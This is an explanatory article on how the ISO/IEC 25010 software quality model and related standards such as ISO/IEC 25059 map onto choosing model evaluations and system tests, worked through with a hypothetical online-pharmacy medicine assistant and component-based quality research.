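# Can ISO/IEC 25010 tell a developer which model evaluations matter for an AI product?

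## What ISO/IEC 25010 says, and what a model evaluation is

ISO/IEC 25010 is an international standard on the quality of software and other information technology products. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it jointly. It defines nine broad qualities that a product can have to a greater or lesser degree, such as reliability, security and safety, and divides them into forty narrower ones. It contains no tests or pass marks, but a team can use the list when it writes requirements or decides what to test.

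Suppose a developer at an online pharmacy is building an assistant to answer customers' questions about medicines. She has to choose a foundation model, a large trained network that its provider offers for many different purposes. For each candidate she has dozens of benchmark scores: medical exam questions, mathematics, coding, rates of invented facts, and resistance to people who try to talk the model into harmful answers. The finished assistant must not give a customer a dangerous dose, must keep working when customers misspell drug names or write in another language, and must not help somebody plan a poisoning. None of these benchmarks tests the finished assistant against those requirements. She needs to know which scores should count in her choice, how high they have to be, and which tests are missing. ISO/IEC 25010 is a natural place to look, because it breaks a vague word like "reliable"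 into parts small enough to measure.

### Nine characteristics and forty sub-characteristics

The current edition of ISO/IEC 25010 (ISO/IEC, 2023) arranges quality as a tree, with nine characteristics at the top and two to eight sub-characteristics under each. The measures are one level further down, in a separate document. The standard belongs to a family called SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation). *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2019) follows one branch of the previous edition from product quality to reliability, then to maturity, and finally to the mean time between failures, which is operating time divided by the number of failures. Most of the scheme's appeal is that a branch like this ends in a number someone can collect.

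The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS 16443:2024* (2024), an identical national adoption of the standard, has the full definitions. In plainer words they come to this:

| Characteristic | The capability of a product to ... | Sub-characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | do what its intended users need, whether or not they have spelled it out | functional completeness, functional correctness, functional appropriateness |
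| Performance efficiency | work within set limits of time, throughput and resources | time behaviour, resource utilization, capacity |
| Compatibility | exchange information with other products and share an environment with them | co-existence, interoperability |
| Interaction capability | let users exchange information with it through its interface and so finish their task | appropriateness recognizability, learnability, operability, user error protection, user engagement, inclusivity, user assistance, self-descriptiveness |
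| Reliability | perform its functions for a set period without interruption or failure | faultlessness, availability, fault tolerance, recoverability |
| Security | give people and other products only the access to data that they have a right to, and fend off attackers | confidentiality, integrity, non-repudiation, accountability, authenticity, resistance |
| Maintainability | let its maintainers change it effectively and efficiently | modularity, reusability, analysability, modifiability, testability |
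| Flexibility | adapt to new requirements, contexts of use or technical environments | adaptability, scalability, installability, replaceability |
| Safety | stay out of states that endanger life, health, property or the environment | operational constraint, risk identification, fail safe, hazard warning, safe integration |

Some of the pharmacy's requirements find a place here easily. Customers who write in another language fall under inclusivity. Others are harder to place. Robustness, the capability to keep required performance when inputs are altered, degraded or unusual, is not among the forty names. Fault tolerance comes close, but its definition concerns faults in hardware or software, and a misspelt drug name is neither. Misuse resistance, the capability of a deployed system to withhold material help from people who intend harm, is missing too. The sub-characteristic "resistance"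 looks like the right home for it until one reads the definition, which is about sustaining operations while under attack. An assistant that patiently explains to a poisoner how to go about it has sustained its operations perfectly well. The safety heading is wide enough for both requirements, since a life can be in danger through a typing error or through malice, but none of its five sub-characteristics singles out either one. (ISO/IEC has a separate quality model for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059.)

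### What safety means in the 2023 edition

Safety is the only entirely new heading in the 2023 edition, and it has five parts. Operational constraint is a product's ability to stay within safe limits when a hazard arises. For example, a radiology device may cap the radiation it releases, whatever the operator enters. Risk identification is the ability to recognise a course of events that could expose life, property or the environment to unacceptable risk. A fail-safe product goes into a safe condition when something breaks, like a traffic light that reverts to blinking red in all directions. Hazard warning is the ability to alert people or internal controls early enough for them to react. Safe integration is the ability to stay safe during and after integration with other components.

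All five apply fairly easily to the pharmacy assistant. It could refuse to state any dose above the maximum in the official leaflet (operational constraint), or pass the conversation to a pharmacist when it cannot find the leaflet (fail safe). Whether the model or ordinary code around it should do these things is a design decision that the definitions don't cover.

According to a note on fail safe in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, it is often very difficult to determine which behaviour of a complex system is safer, and a team can then use hazard analysis and risk assessment to derive its safety goals and requirements. The sub-characteristic therefore names a concern, but the team needs other methods to find out what it requires for their product. For example, refusing to answer a question about an overdose might be the safe behaviour or the worst thing an assistant could do.

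### From ISO/IEC 9126 to three standards

ISO/IEC (1991) published the first version of the tree as ISO/IEC 9126, with six characteristics meant to describe software quality "with minimal overlap": functionality, reliability, usability, efficiency, maintainability and portability. ISO/IEC (2001) kept the six, made the sub-characteristics a binding part of the text and introduced quality in use, the outcome when particular people use a system in a particular context.

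The first edition of ISO/IEC 25010 (ISO/IEC, 2011) contained a model of product quality with eight characteristics and a model of quality in use with five. Security and compatibility became top-level characteristics of product quality. *Operationalised product quality models and assessment* (2016) describes the move from 9126 as changing a few classifications but not the hierarchy, with detailed measures still missing. The software architects at arc42, a project that publishes a free template for documenting software architecture, objected that safety was not a top-level characteristic.

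The latest revision dealt with that objection and split the document into three. ISO/IEC 25010 kept product quality, and ISO/IEC 25019 took over quality in use. Both came out in November 2023. ISO/IEC (2024) published the third part, ISO/IEC 25002, in March 2024. It explains what a quality model is and how to use one. The revision also renamed usability to interaction capability, portability to flexibility, and maturity to faultlessness.

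The change from "usability" to "interaction capability" is a change in meaning. "Usability" moved to ISO/IEC 25019, where it refers to the outcome of use, which is whether people in a given setting reach their goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Interaction capability is what the product contributes to that outcome.

ISO/IEC 25019 (ISO/IEC, 2023) defines quality in use as the extent to which a system or product, in a specified context of use, satisfies or exceeds its stakeholders' needs to achieve beneficial goals. The context of use includes the users and their goals, tasks, resources and surroundings, and the team has to specify it again when it changes. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25019* lists three characteristics of quality in use. Beneficialness covers usability, accessibility and suitability. Freedom from risk covers risks to money, the environment and society, health, and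 life. Acceptability covers experience, trustworthiness and compliance.

Read strictly, then, the pharmacy's first requirement is about quality in use, specifically the sub-characteristic "freedom from health risk". Whether a customer comes to harm from a wrong dose depends on the assistant's answer, but also on who asked, what else they take, and whether they check the leaflet before taking anything. Examining the assistant alone therefore cannot establish freedom from health risk, though good product quality makes it more likely.

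### Products, components and the uses of the standard

ISO/IEC defines a product as an information technology product that forms part of an information system. Its components can be subsystems, software, firmware, hardware, data or communication infrastructure. ISO/IEC 25002 (ISO/IEC, 2024) adds two points that are important for AI. A component is any entity with a discrete structure within a system, considered at a particular level of analysis, and it can sometimes be a product itself. A product excludes its users, but the information system includes them.

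A language model fits the definition of a component, but it is also a product to the company that sells it. The nine characteristics can therefore apply to the model alone or to the whole assistant, and "the product is functionally correct" can be true of one and false of the other. People who compare a vendor's quality report with their own requirements should probably check first which of the two the report covers.

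ISO/IEC lists seven activities that can benefit from the tree. The three that matter most to the pharmacy's developer are eliciting and defining requirements, checking that a set of requirements is comprehensive, and identifying test objectives. The other four concern design objectives, quality control criteria, acceptance criteria, and measures. Most of the list was already in the 2001 version of ISO/IEC 9126.

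These are modest uses, and the standard seems well suited to them. To check that her requirements are comprehensive, for example, the developer goes through the forty names and asks whether she has forgotten any. She finds two gaps that a benchmark table would not have shown. Under accountability, nobody has required a record of which staff member changed the assistant's instructions. Under recoverability, there is no requirement for what happens to a conversation after an outage.

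Test objectives help her less. "Find out whether the assistant gives accurate results" is a test objective, but it doesn't specify what to test, which questions to use, or what result would be good enough. The companion standard on measures, ISO/IEC 25023, is being revised to match the 2023 tree. In the draft, ISO/IEC (2026) explicitly declines to give ranges of values for ratings or grades of compliance, because they depend on the kind of product, the integrity level and the users' needs. This is reasonable for a standard that covers everything from payroll software to radiology devices, but it means the developer has to find her own thresholds.

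### Model evaluations, system tests and allocation

The model is the trained network alone. The system is everything the pharmacy deploys: the model with its prompts, a database of official leaflets, a tool that looks up which medicines are in stock, a filter on the replies, the chat window, and the procedure by which a pharmacist takes over difficult conversations. Developers usually also call this the product, although the ISO/IEC definition of a product would leave the pharmacist out. The scaffold is the software between the model and the rest of the system, which prepares the model's input and handles its output. Here the scaffold finds the leaflet, places it in front of the customer's question, sends both to the model and passes the reply to the filter.

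A model evaluation tests the model under fixed inputs and settings. One kind is a benchmark, which has a set list of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Another is a red-team exercise, in which people or programs act as attackers and try to draw out harmful behaviour. A system test instead examines the assembled product under conditions similar to real use.

Both are behavioural measures in the standard's terms. ISO/IEC separates these from inherent measures, which come from inspecting a product without running it, and from measures of quality in use, which come from real or simulated use. An example in the Bureau of Indian Standards text applies all three to a single quality. Reviewers can check whether a program's menus conform to design guidelines, testers can see how far users succeed in operating the menus, and observers can see whether people get their tasks done. A company that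 rents a language model over the internet can't inspect the model's internals, so its evaluation of the model starts with behavioural measures.

The draft of ISO/IEC 25023 even contains the formula for an ordinary benchmark score. Under functional correctness, ISO/IEC defines a measure named functional accuracy:

$$X = 1 - \frac{A}{B}$$

Here $B$ is the number of test cases for a function and $A$ is the number that do not meet the specified threshold. In the worked example, an image classifier gets 10 of 100 pictures wrong and so scores 0.9.

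Suppose the pharmacy's candidate model fails 80 of 1,000 medical exam questions, which gives it a functional accuracy of 0.92. The developer then puts 500 questions from real customers to the assembled assistant, and 60 of the answers are wrong. The functional accuracy is now 0.88, by the same formula and under the same sub-characteristic, but the developer has tested the whole system instead of the model, and used customers' questions instead of exam questions. If the scaffold fetched the wrong leaflet for half of the 60, a better model might not have helped with those. The draft cautions that the value of a measure depends on the quality and extent of the testing, including the adequacy of the test cases. Most of the difficulty in evaluating a model lies there, because it can take almost any text as input.

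Correctness gets most of the attention in at least one field. *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) used the headings of the 2023 edition to classify the aims of published designs in which several language-model agents divide up programming work. Functional correctness was considered in 97 designs (91.5%), functional completeness in 24.5% and functional appropriateness in 11.3%. Maintainability and performance efficiency were each considered in about half. The count covers only what designers considered in software engineering, so it does not show that other products neglect the same qualities. Still, ready-made benchmarks are easiest to find for correctness, so a developer who starts from the available scores will tend to focus on it too.

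Allocation, which means assigning each component its share of a system requirement, would connect her requirement to her scores. If the pharmacy will accept at most one dangerous answer in 100,000 questions about doses, somebody has to decide how often the scaffold may fetch the wrong leaflet, how often the model may misread the right one, and how many of the resulting errors the filter and the pharmacist must catch. A particular model evaluation then matters because one of these numbers depends on it. The tree does not allocate requirements to components, since it splits a quality of the assistant into narrower qualities of the same assistant.

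The word "allocation" also has no entry in the draft of the family's new vocabulary, ISO/IEC 25000-2. The nearest term there is "deployment", which ISO/IEC (2026) defines as translating requirements from one type to another "in the same system level", for example from quality in use to product quality. The missing entry is not very significant, because the draft omits by design terms that ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, the standard on system life cycle processes, already defines.

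## Which qualities can be tested on a component and which only on the whole system

Software engineers faced the pharmacy's problem long before companies could rent language models. A company that builds a program from ready-made parts wants to predict how good the program will be before assembling it. It can predict some qualities from the supplier's figures for each part, but not others. In *Concerning Predictability in Dependable Component-Based Systems*, Crnkovic, Larsson and Preiss (2005) sorted qualities by what a developer must know besides the properties of the parts. Their examples come from web servers and real-time control software, but a rented language model is also a ready-made part, and it is harder to inspect than most.

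### Three ways to take a quality apart

Before they sort anything, Crnkovic and colleagues separate three activities that all go by the name of decomposition.

Classification decomposition splits a quality of an object into narrower qualities of the same object. For example, a designer using ISO/IEC 9126, the forerunner of ISO/IEC 25010, can go from efficiency to resource utilisation and then to power consumption in watts.

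Realisation decomposition relates a quality of a whole system to the properties of its parts and how they are joined. For example, the power consumption of a two-component system is the sum of the two components' consumption.

Analysis decomposition splits a goal into smaller goals. Crnkovic and colleagues only sketch it, so this example uses the pharmacy assistant. The goal "no customer takes a dangerous dose because of the assistant" could be split into "every dose in a reply matches the leaflet" and "customers with kidney disease are sent to the pharmacist". Both smaller goals are still requirements on the assistant as a whole, and the team has yet to decide which components will meet them.

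In the power example, a developer can go from classification to realisation by following the tree down to watts and then adding up the components' watts. This works because power is the same kind of property in a component as in the whole system, and because the components' values can be added. Most of the qualities the pharmacy cares about have neither feature, so for them the step is not automatic.

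Two products can have identical branches of the ISO tree and still need different model evaluations, because the tree doesn't include a product's design. Suppose two pharmacies have the same requirement under functional correctness: at most one dangerous answer in 100,000 questions about doses. At the first, the model answers from what it learned in training, so the pharmacy needs to know how often the model recalls a dose incorrectly. At the second, the scaffold copies the dose word for word from the official leaflet, and the model only has to work out which medicine the customer means. That pharmacy can ignore errors in recalling doses, but it needs to know how often the model confuses two drug names.

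The standards family doesn't claim otherwise. ISO/IEC 25030, its standard on quality requirements, uses the quality models to categorise requirements and as a basis for quantifying them (ISO/IEC, 2019). Classifying requirements this way gives realisation a measurable property of the whole system to start from.

### What a developer has to know besides the parts

Crnkovic and colleagues sort properties into five classes. They call a set of interacting components an assembly, $A$, and write $P(A)$ for a property of the assembly and $P(c_i)$ for a property of component $i$.

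A directly composable property depends on the same property of the components and on nothing else:

$$P(A) = f(P(c_1), P(c_2), \ldots, P(c_n))$$

Static memory, the fixed amount of memory a program occupies, is their example, and $f$ is a plain sum:

$$M(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} M(c_i)$$

When memory grows during use, the total is harder to calculate from the components. But if the designers give each component a fixed budget, the sum of the budgets is an upper limit for the whole system. Properties that can be added up this way are the easiest to predict, and the prediction holds in every application that uses the same components.

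Speed under load also depends on how the parts are arranged. Crnkovic and colleagues take a web application in which $x$ clients send requests to a server with $y$ threads, each of which can work on one request at a time. The time per transaction is

$$\frac{T}{N} = ax + b\,\frac{x}{y} + cy$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants of the particular implementation. The term $ax$ covers competition among clients for access to the server, $bx/y$ the wait for a free thread, and $cy$ the competition among threads for the database. Adding threads shortens one queue and lengthens another, so there is a best number of them, $y = \sqrt{bx/c}$. With 100 clients, $b = 4$ and $c = 1$, it is 20 threads, and the two terms that contain $y$ come to 40 units of time. With 10 threads, or with 40, they come to 50. Nobody has improved or damaged a component in the meantime. Properties like this one are architecture-related,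 because $f$ needs the software architecture $SA$ as a further input:

$$P(A) = f(P(c_1), \ldots, P(c_n), SA)$$

A derived property depends on several different properties of the components:

$$P(A) = f\begin{pmatrix} P_1(c_1) & \cdots & P_1(c_n) \\ \vdots & & \vdots \\ P_k(c_1) & \cdots & P_k(c_n) \end{pmatrix}$$

The example is the end-to-end deadline of a real-time system, the longest time that may pass between the start of the first component in a chain and the finish of the last. Two component properties go into it: the worst-case execution time, and the period, which is the interval at which a component starts again. The same ingredients give the worst-case latency $L_i$ of a single component when others can interrupt it:

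$$L_i^{(m+1)} = w_i + B_i + \sum_{j} \left\lceil \frac{L_i^{(m)}}{T_j} \right\rceil w_j$$

Here $w$ is the worst-case execution time, $B_i$ is the time component $i$ can spend blocked, and $T_j$ is the period of component $j$. The sum runs over all components with a higher priority. The developer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until $w$ stops changing. For example, suppose a component needs 3 milliseconds and is never blocked, but one higher-priority component takes 2 milliseconds out of every 4. The estimate goes from 3 to 5 to 7 milliseconds and stays there. A supplier who sells only the first component could not have calculated this result, because it depends on the other component.

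Some derived properties appear only in the assembly, not in any single component. Crnkovic and colleagues write that the main challenge with these is to identify which component properties influence them. The developer with her table of benchmark scores has the same problem, because she can't tell which of the model properties they measure affect these qualities in her product.

The remaining two classes bring in the outside world. A usage-dependent property changes with the usage profile, the inputs a system or component meets in use, with their frequencies:

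$$P(A, U) = f(P(c_i, U'_i))$$

$U$ is the profile of the assembly and $U'_i$ is the resulting profile of component $i$. Reliability is a property of this type. Crnkovic and colleagues describe one method that tests each component under its own profile, works out how often each one runs, and combines the test results with those frequencies. The frequencies can come, for instance, from a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each next step from the present one.

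Deriving $U'_i$ from $U$ is difficult. The pharmacy can find out what its customers type, but the model receives each question after the scaffold has added a leaflet and a page of instructions. The model's profile therefore depends on software that may not exist yet when the provider runs the benchmarks.

An old measurement can still apply to a new use. If the new profile lies wholly inside the old one, the property stays between the lowest and highest values found before, although its average may change. Suppose a model gets 1% of questions about common medicines wrong and 10% of questions about rare ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, its error rate is 5.5%. The rate is 1.45% for customers who ask about common medicines 95% of the time, and 8.2% for a hospital ward where 80% of the questions concern rare drugs. All three rates lie between 1% and 10%. These bounds are useful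 only because the questions were grouped and each group's error rate was known. For single questions, the bounds would be 0% and 100%, because each answer is either right or wrong. If customers write in a language that the benchmark left out, the old measurement provides no bounds.

Finally, a property can depend on the state of the system's surroundings, $C$, even when the profile is known. With $S$ for the whole system,

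$$P(S, U, C) = f(P(c_i, U'_i), C)$$

Safety, for example, depends on the whole system. An assistant that gets the same questions and makes the same errors is less dangerous at a pharmacy counter, where a trained person reads each answer, than on a phone, where customers read the answers unchecked.

### Reliability, security and safety

Real qualities often belong to more than one class. There are 26 ways to combine two or more of the five, and Crnkovic and colleagues went through all of them looking for examples. They found one for only eight:

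| Example | Classes it combines |
|---|---|
| Scalability | directly composable, architecture-related |
| Timeliness | architecture-related, derived |
| Reliability | architecture-related, usage-dependent |
| Responsiveness | directly composable, architecture-related, usage-dependent |
| Security, first entry | usage-dependent, environment-dependent |
| Security, second entry | architecture-related, derived, usage-dependent |
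| Safety | derived, usage-dependent, environment-dependent |
| Cost | directly composable, architecture-related, derived, environment-dependent |

The list includes security twice without explaining why, and its entries for responsiveness and cost break the paper's own rules, which say that a directly composable property cannot also be derived, usage-dependent or dependent on the environment. It is probably best to treat the entries as the considered opinion of three experienced engineers. The pharmacy can still be fairly confident that reliability, security and safety all depend on something that no component supplier can measure alone.

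Crnkovic and colleagues call safety "a system attribute, neither a component nor an assembly attribute", and say it does not exist at component level. Building upwards from parts therefore fails, so they recommend starting from the system and its surroundings and asking what the components must achieve. Aircraft engineers do this when they turn a safety target into a required detection rate. In this approach, component figures serve as selection criteria. A known failure rate from earlier applications can make the safety estimate more precise, but a team that begins with a component it already owns may end up with a less safe system, because the component imposes its own constraints.

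ISO/IEC's wording is more generous to components. In the draft of ISO/IEC 25023, ISO/IEC defines product quality as the capability of a product "or its components" to satisfy needs, and it makes no exception for safety. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The five sub-characteristics of safety are capabilities, such as giving a warning early enough, and a component can have a capability. Whether the capability keeps anybody from harm still depends on what surrounds it. (Whether misuse resistance is an exception, a kind of safety that a model can have by itself, is in dispute.)

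### The nine characteristics by level of test

The table below applies the five classes to ISO/IEC 25010, splitting a characteristic where its sub-characteristics belong to different classes. "Paper" marks qualities that Crnkovic and colleagues discussed, either directly or as a close equivalent, and "Inferred" marks classes that come from applying their definitions to the ISO terms. Both testing columns are entirely inferred, since the paper is much older than products built on language models.

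| Characteristic | Class | Basis | What a test of the model alone can show | What needs the assembled product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability: correctness | derived, usage-dependent | inferred | share of right answers on a fixed set of questions | share of right answers to real customers, with the leaflets the scaffold actually finds |
| Functional suitability: completeness, appropriateness | architecture-related | inferred | whether the model can do a task when it has all the information | whether every task has a working path from start to finish |
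| Performance efficiency: resource utilization | directly composable | paper (memory, power) | memory and computation per call | the sum over all components and repeated calls |
| Performance efficiency: time behaviour, capacity | architecture-related, derived, usage-dependent | paper; capacity inferred | time for one call with an input of given length | time until the customer sees an answer at the busiest hour |
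| Compatibility | architecture-related | inferred | how often the output has the required format | whether the stock tool accepts the output and returns the right item |
| Interaction capability: inclusivity, user assistance, self-descriptiveness | usage-dependent | inferred | quality of answers by language and reading level | whether customers with different needs finish their task |
| Interaction capability: the other five | derived, usage-dependent | inferred | very little | trials with people at the chat window |
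| Reliability: faultlessness | architecture-related, usage-dependent | paper (as reliability) | error rate under an assumed profile | error rate under the real profile, after filters and checks |
| Reliability: availability, fault tolerance, recoverability | architecture-related, plus the repair process | paper for availability; rest inferred | almost nothing | behaviour when the team switches components off |
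| Security: confidentiality, integrity | architecture-related, derived, usage-dependent | paper | how often the model reveals text that it should keep secret | whether a secret reaches somebody without the right to see it |
| Security: resistance | usage-dependent, environment-dependent | inferred from the paper's entry for security | share of known attack texts that succeed | attacks through every route into the product |
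| Security: non-repudiation, accountability, authenticity | architecture-related, derived | inferred | nothing | inspection of logs and sign-in checks |
| Maintainability | no single class | paper | how far answers change between two versions | how long a change takes and what else it breaks |
| Flexibility: scalability | directly composable, architecture-related | paper | requests per second for one copy | the same figure as copies and customers increase |
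| Flexibility: adaptability, installability, replaceability | architecture-related | inferred | performance on a new kind of task | system tests after the team swaps the model |
| Safety: risk identification, hazard warning | usage-dependent | inferred | whether the model recognises an overdose in a message | whether a warning reaches a person in time |
| Safety: operational constraint, fail safe, safe integration | architecture-related | inferred | how often the model obeys a stated limit | whether the limit holds when the model ignores it |
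| Safety as a whole | derived, usage-dependent, environment-dependent | paper | error rates that a hazard analysis asks for | the chance of harm among these customers |

Model tests are useful in most rows, but they usually measure only part of what the quality depends on, and the developer cannot tell how much of that part she needs until she knows the system's design. Resource utilization is the only quality she can almost assess just by adding up suppliers' figures, and even that depends on the length of customers' messages.

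ISO/IEC 25010 defines functional correctness as the capability to provide accurate results "when used by intended users". It therefore depends on the usage profile as well as the model, although many benchmarks test it on the model alone.

An earlier count is more encouraging. Larsson (2004), *Predicting Quality Attributes in Component-based Software Systems*, the thesis from which the classification grew, placed several dozen attributes in the five classes. Directly composable and architecture-related attributes made up 63% of the distribution, usage-dependent ones 12% and environment-dependent ones 7%. Larsson concluded that developers can determine many attributes of a system by reasoning about its components. But the list includes many technical and design attributes, such as footprint, modularity and version consistency, and each counts as much as safety does. The percentages are therefore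 of little use for a product whose most important requirements are in the two smallest classes.

Crnkovic and colleagues doubt that anyone can derive a system's dependability from its components. When one component of a working system is replaced, they think it more feasible to reason from the properties of the old system and those of the new component. The pharmacy will face such a replacement every time its provider retires a model. It will have logs of what the scaffold sent to the old model, so it can give the new one the same inputs. That removes much of the problem with $U'_i$, as long as the new model's answers don't change what customers type next.

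### Whether engineers sort requirements the same way

A table like this is of limited use if two people on a team would put the same requirement in different rows. The best available figures on this kind of agreement come from *Using the ISO/IEC 9126 product quality model to classify defects* (Vetro', Zazworka and colleagues, 2012). Six people read reports of 78 defects in a commercial web application and assigned each defect to one or more ISO/IEC 9126 characteristics and sub-characteristics. Three were master's students, and three were experienced software engineers who co-authored the study. Four of the six judged each defect.

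The researchers measured agreement between pairs of raters with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $P_e$ the share that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Because a rater could choose several characteristics, they used a weighted form that gives partial credit for overlapping choices. For the six main characteristics kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.61, and for the sub-characteristics from about 0.14 to 0.49. Experience made no difference at the upper level, but the engineers agreed with each other more than the students did at the lower one.

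Extra written guidelines didn't help. Agreement was lower in the session that used them, and all six raters called them not very useful. Discussion worked better, as the students resolved all five of their complete disagreements in meetings afterwards and the engineers resolved three of their four. The raters complained that the defect reports contained too little information, and none of them knew the software, so a team that sorts requirements for its own product would probably do better.

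Vetro' and colleagues consider the main characteristics reliable enough to use and advise care with the sub-characteristics. That advice is reasonable for sorting defects but awkward for choosing tests. Seven of the nine characteristics in the table above had to be split, so the level at which people agree is too coarse to show whether a test belongs to the model or to the product. One of the most common confusions in the experiment was between suitability and accuracy, which correspond roughly to functional appropriateness and functional correctness in the current edition. Vetro' and colleagues expected agreement to be slightly lower still under ISO/IEC 25010 because it has more sub-characteristics.

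In *The use and usefulness of the ISO/IEC 9126 quality standard*, Al-Kilidar, Cox and Kitchenham (2005) needed quality ratings of software designs for an experiment with 158 final-year computing and engineering students. Both the students and the experimenters found the standard ambiguous, its list of characteristics incomplete, and its measures overlapping. The researchers judged it unsuitable for measuring the quality of designs and expressed serious doubts about the validity of the whole standard. Those broader doubts seem too strong, because designs have no running program to measure and so are the hardest case for a standard like this. Still, ISO/IEC 9126 was meant to cover intermediate products such as designs.

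The measures in ISO 9126 had a similar weakness. According to *Identification and analysis of attributes and base measures within ISO 9126*, the standard's more than 250 derived measures are built from 80 base measures that lack detailed descriptions, which leaves a lot to individual interpretation.

Some of the disagreement may come from the standard's strict hierarchy. arc42 objects that it forces each quality into one place when practitioners would want it in several. Its examples from the 2011 edition include testability, which the standard puts under maintainability although many people also count it towards reliability, and availability, which the standard puts under reliability although a system that is down is also unusable. arc42's own scheme uses tags, so one quality can have several labels. arc42 also criticizes the standard for lacking worked examples, which might have helped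 the raters more than further definitions.

The developer can avoid part of this problem by asking about the requirement itself rather than the name of the quality. Larsson classified an attribute by asking five questions: whether one can analyse it from the same attribute of the components, from that attribute together with the architecture, or from several different component attributes, and whether one needs the usage profile or information about the surroundings. People don't answer these uniformly either. When twelve researchers classified a long list of attributes, 67% of their answers matched Crnkovic and Larsson's own classification in *Classification of quality attributes for predictability in component-based systems*. The researchers had low confidence in around 60% of their answers, mainly because the attributes were vaguely defined.

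The requirement "at most one dangerous answer in 100,000 questions about doses" is much more specific than "reliability". To assess it, the developer can work from the different error rates of the scaffold, the model and the filter. She cannot combine a single attribute across all the components, whether or not she takes the architecture into account, because the filter has no rate of dangerous answers of its own. She also needs the usage profile, since some medicines are easier to confuse than others, and some information about the customers, since a dose that is safe for an adult can be dangerous for a child. All of this applies whether she files the requirement under functional correctness, reliability or safety.

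## Quality models written for AI: ISO/IEC 25059 and Japan's machine learning guideline

The pharmacy's developer still doesn't know which tests to run for her dose requirement. ISO/IEC 25010 covers software of every kind, so documents written specifically for AI might help her more. ISO/IEC 25059 extends the ISO tree to AI systems. A guideline from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute, starts from the finished product and works inwards to the model and its training data.

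Suppose the developer consults each document about her requirement of at most one dangerous answer in 100,000 questions about doses. Can she find an evaluation to run on the model and the score the model must reach?

### What ISO/IEC 25059 adds to the tree

ISO/IEC (2023) published the first edition of ISO/IEC 25059 in June 2023, five months before the current edition of ISO/IEC 25010. It therefore extends the 2011 tree, which has no safety heading. ISO/IEC's reason for a separate quality model is that AI systems can replace human decision-making, rely on noisy or incomplete data, behave probabilistically and adapt during operation. The eight headings stay as they were, with five new sub-characteristics of product quality underneath them:

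| New sub-characteristic | Heading | The degree to which ... | Example at the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional adaptability | functional suitability | the system accurately learns from data or from the results of its own actions, and uses this in later predictions | it picks up new brand names from pharmacists' corrections |
| User controllability | usability | a user can intervene appropriately and in time | a customer stops an answer and asks for a pharmacist |
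| Transparency | usability | appropriate information about the system reaches the people concerned | customers learn which leaflets the answers rely on |
| Robustness | reliability | the system keeps its level of functional correctness under any circumstances | a misspelt drug name still leads to the right dose |
| Intervenability | security | an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm | staff switch off dose answers after a faulty update |

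ISO/IEC 25059 also adds transparency to quality in use, along with "societal and ethical risk mitigation", a broad category that includes fairness, privacy and labour practices.

The misspelt drug name now fits under robustness, because ISO/IEC's list of circumstances includes unseen, biased, adversarial and invalid inputs. But the definition is hard to test against, since no test covers "any circumstances". Robustness also means keeping a level of correctness, so an assistant that gets 40% of its answers wrong, with or without spelling mistakes, counts as fully robust. The developer needs to set a limit on errors before she can use a robustness score to judge safety.

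Misuse resistance is still missing. Robustness covers adversarial inputs, but only in terms of whether the results are correct, and instructions for poisoning someone can be correct. Intervenability would let staff block a suspicious customer, but only if somebody notices in time.

More functional adaptability isn't always better. ISO/IEC warns that a system can reinforce its own earlier choices and make bad outcomes more likely. It would therefore be hard to set a pass mark for functional adaptability without knowing the product.

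ISO/IEC 25059 keeps the 2011 definition of functional correctness, the degree to which a product or system provides correct results with the needed precision, but adds a note that AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". It adds this because people expect a certain error rate from machine learning, so evaluators have to measure both correctness and incorrectness carefully. A wrong dose in ordinary software is a bug to be fixed, but in the assistant it may be one of an expected number, and someone has to decide what number is acceptable. The standard refers to another document for ways to measure errors in classifiers but sets no acceptable rate. It also warns of trade-offs between correctness, robustness and performance efficiency, so the developer can't set her limits for each one separately.

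ISO/IEC 25059 covers AI systems, and its new definitions refer to an AI system throughout. It mentions machine learning models only in passing. For example, the information that a transparent developer can disclose includes the system's decomposition, its machine learning models and performance benchmarks. That gives the pharmacy a reason to ask its supplier for benchmark results, but the standard doesn't connect any benchmark to a requirement, so it doesn't supply the evaluation or the score. ISO/IEC offers it only as a common vocabulary and a checklist for completeness.

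### What TS 25058 asks an evaluator to do

ISO/IEC TS 25058 (ISO/IEC, 2024) is a technical specification for evaluating an AI system against this quality model. Its introduction rules out exact measurements and thresholds because they vary with the nature of each system. For many sub-characteristics, the guidance is a single sentence referring the reader to the general measures in ISO/IEC 25023:2016. There is much more guidance on functional correctness, robustness and user controllability.

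For functional correctness, the evaluator chooses measures that suit the type of problem and the stakeholders' objectives, then picks from a list of test methods. One is metamorphic testing, which checks a relationship between inputs and outputs. The pharmacy could ask the same question with and without a spelling mistake and require the same dose both times. It wouldn't need to know the right dose, so it could run thousands of these tests with little effort. However, an assistant that gave the same wrong dose twice would pass. Other methods include expert panels, scenarios from stakeholders, simulation, and field trials for cases where real conditions may differ from test conditions.

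ISO/IEC also describes a procedure for evaluating the model itself. The team compares candidate models on a validation dataset, then tests the chosen one again on new data. Both datasets should represent actual operating conditions and not overlap with the training data. The team chooses the final settings, such as the cut-off above which a classifier raises an alarm, with the business users, and keeps measuring correctness in production. This procedure suits a company that trains its own models. The pharmacy can follow most of it with rented models, but it can't easily check whether a public exam question was in a provider's training data, so it would do better to write its own questions.

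For robustness, the specification replaces "any circumstances" with conditions an evaluator can test. The evaluator first describes the normal operating conditions using clearly defined attributes, then tests the system across their whole range, with simulated data if necessary. Next, the evaluator runs stress tests with rare and abnormal events to find the system's breaking points. At the pharmacy, the attributes might be the customer's language, the length of the message and the number of wrong letters in a drug name. If answers start to go wrong at three wrong letters, that is a breaking point, and the developer must decide for herself whether it is good enough.

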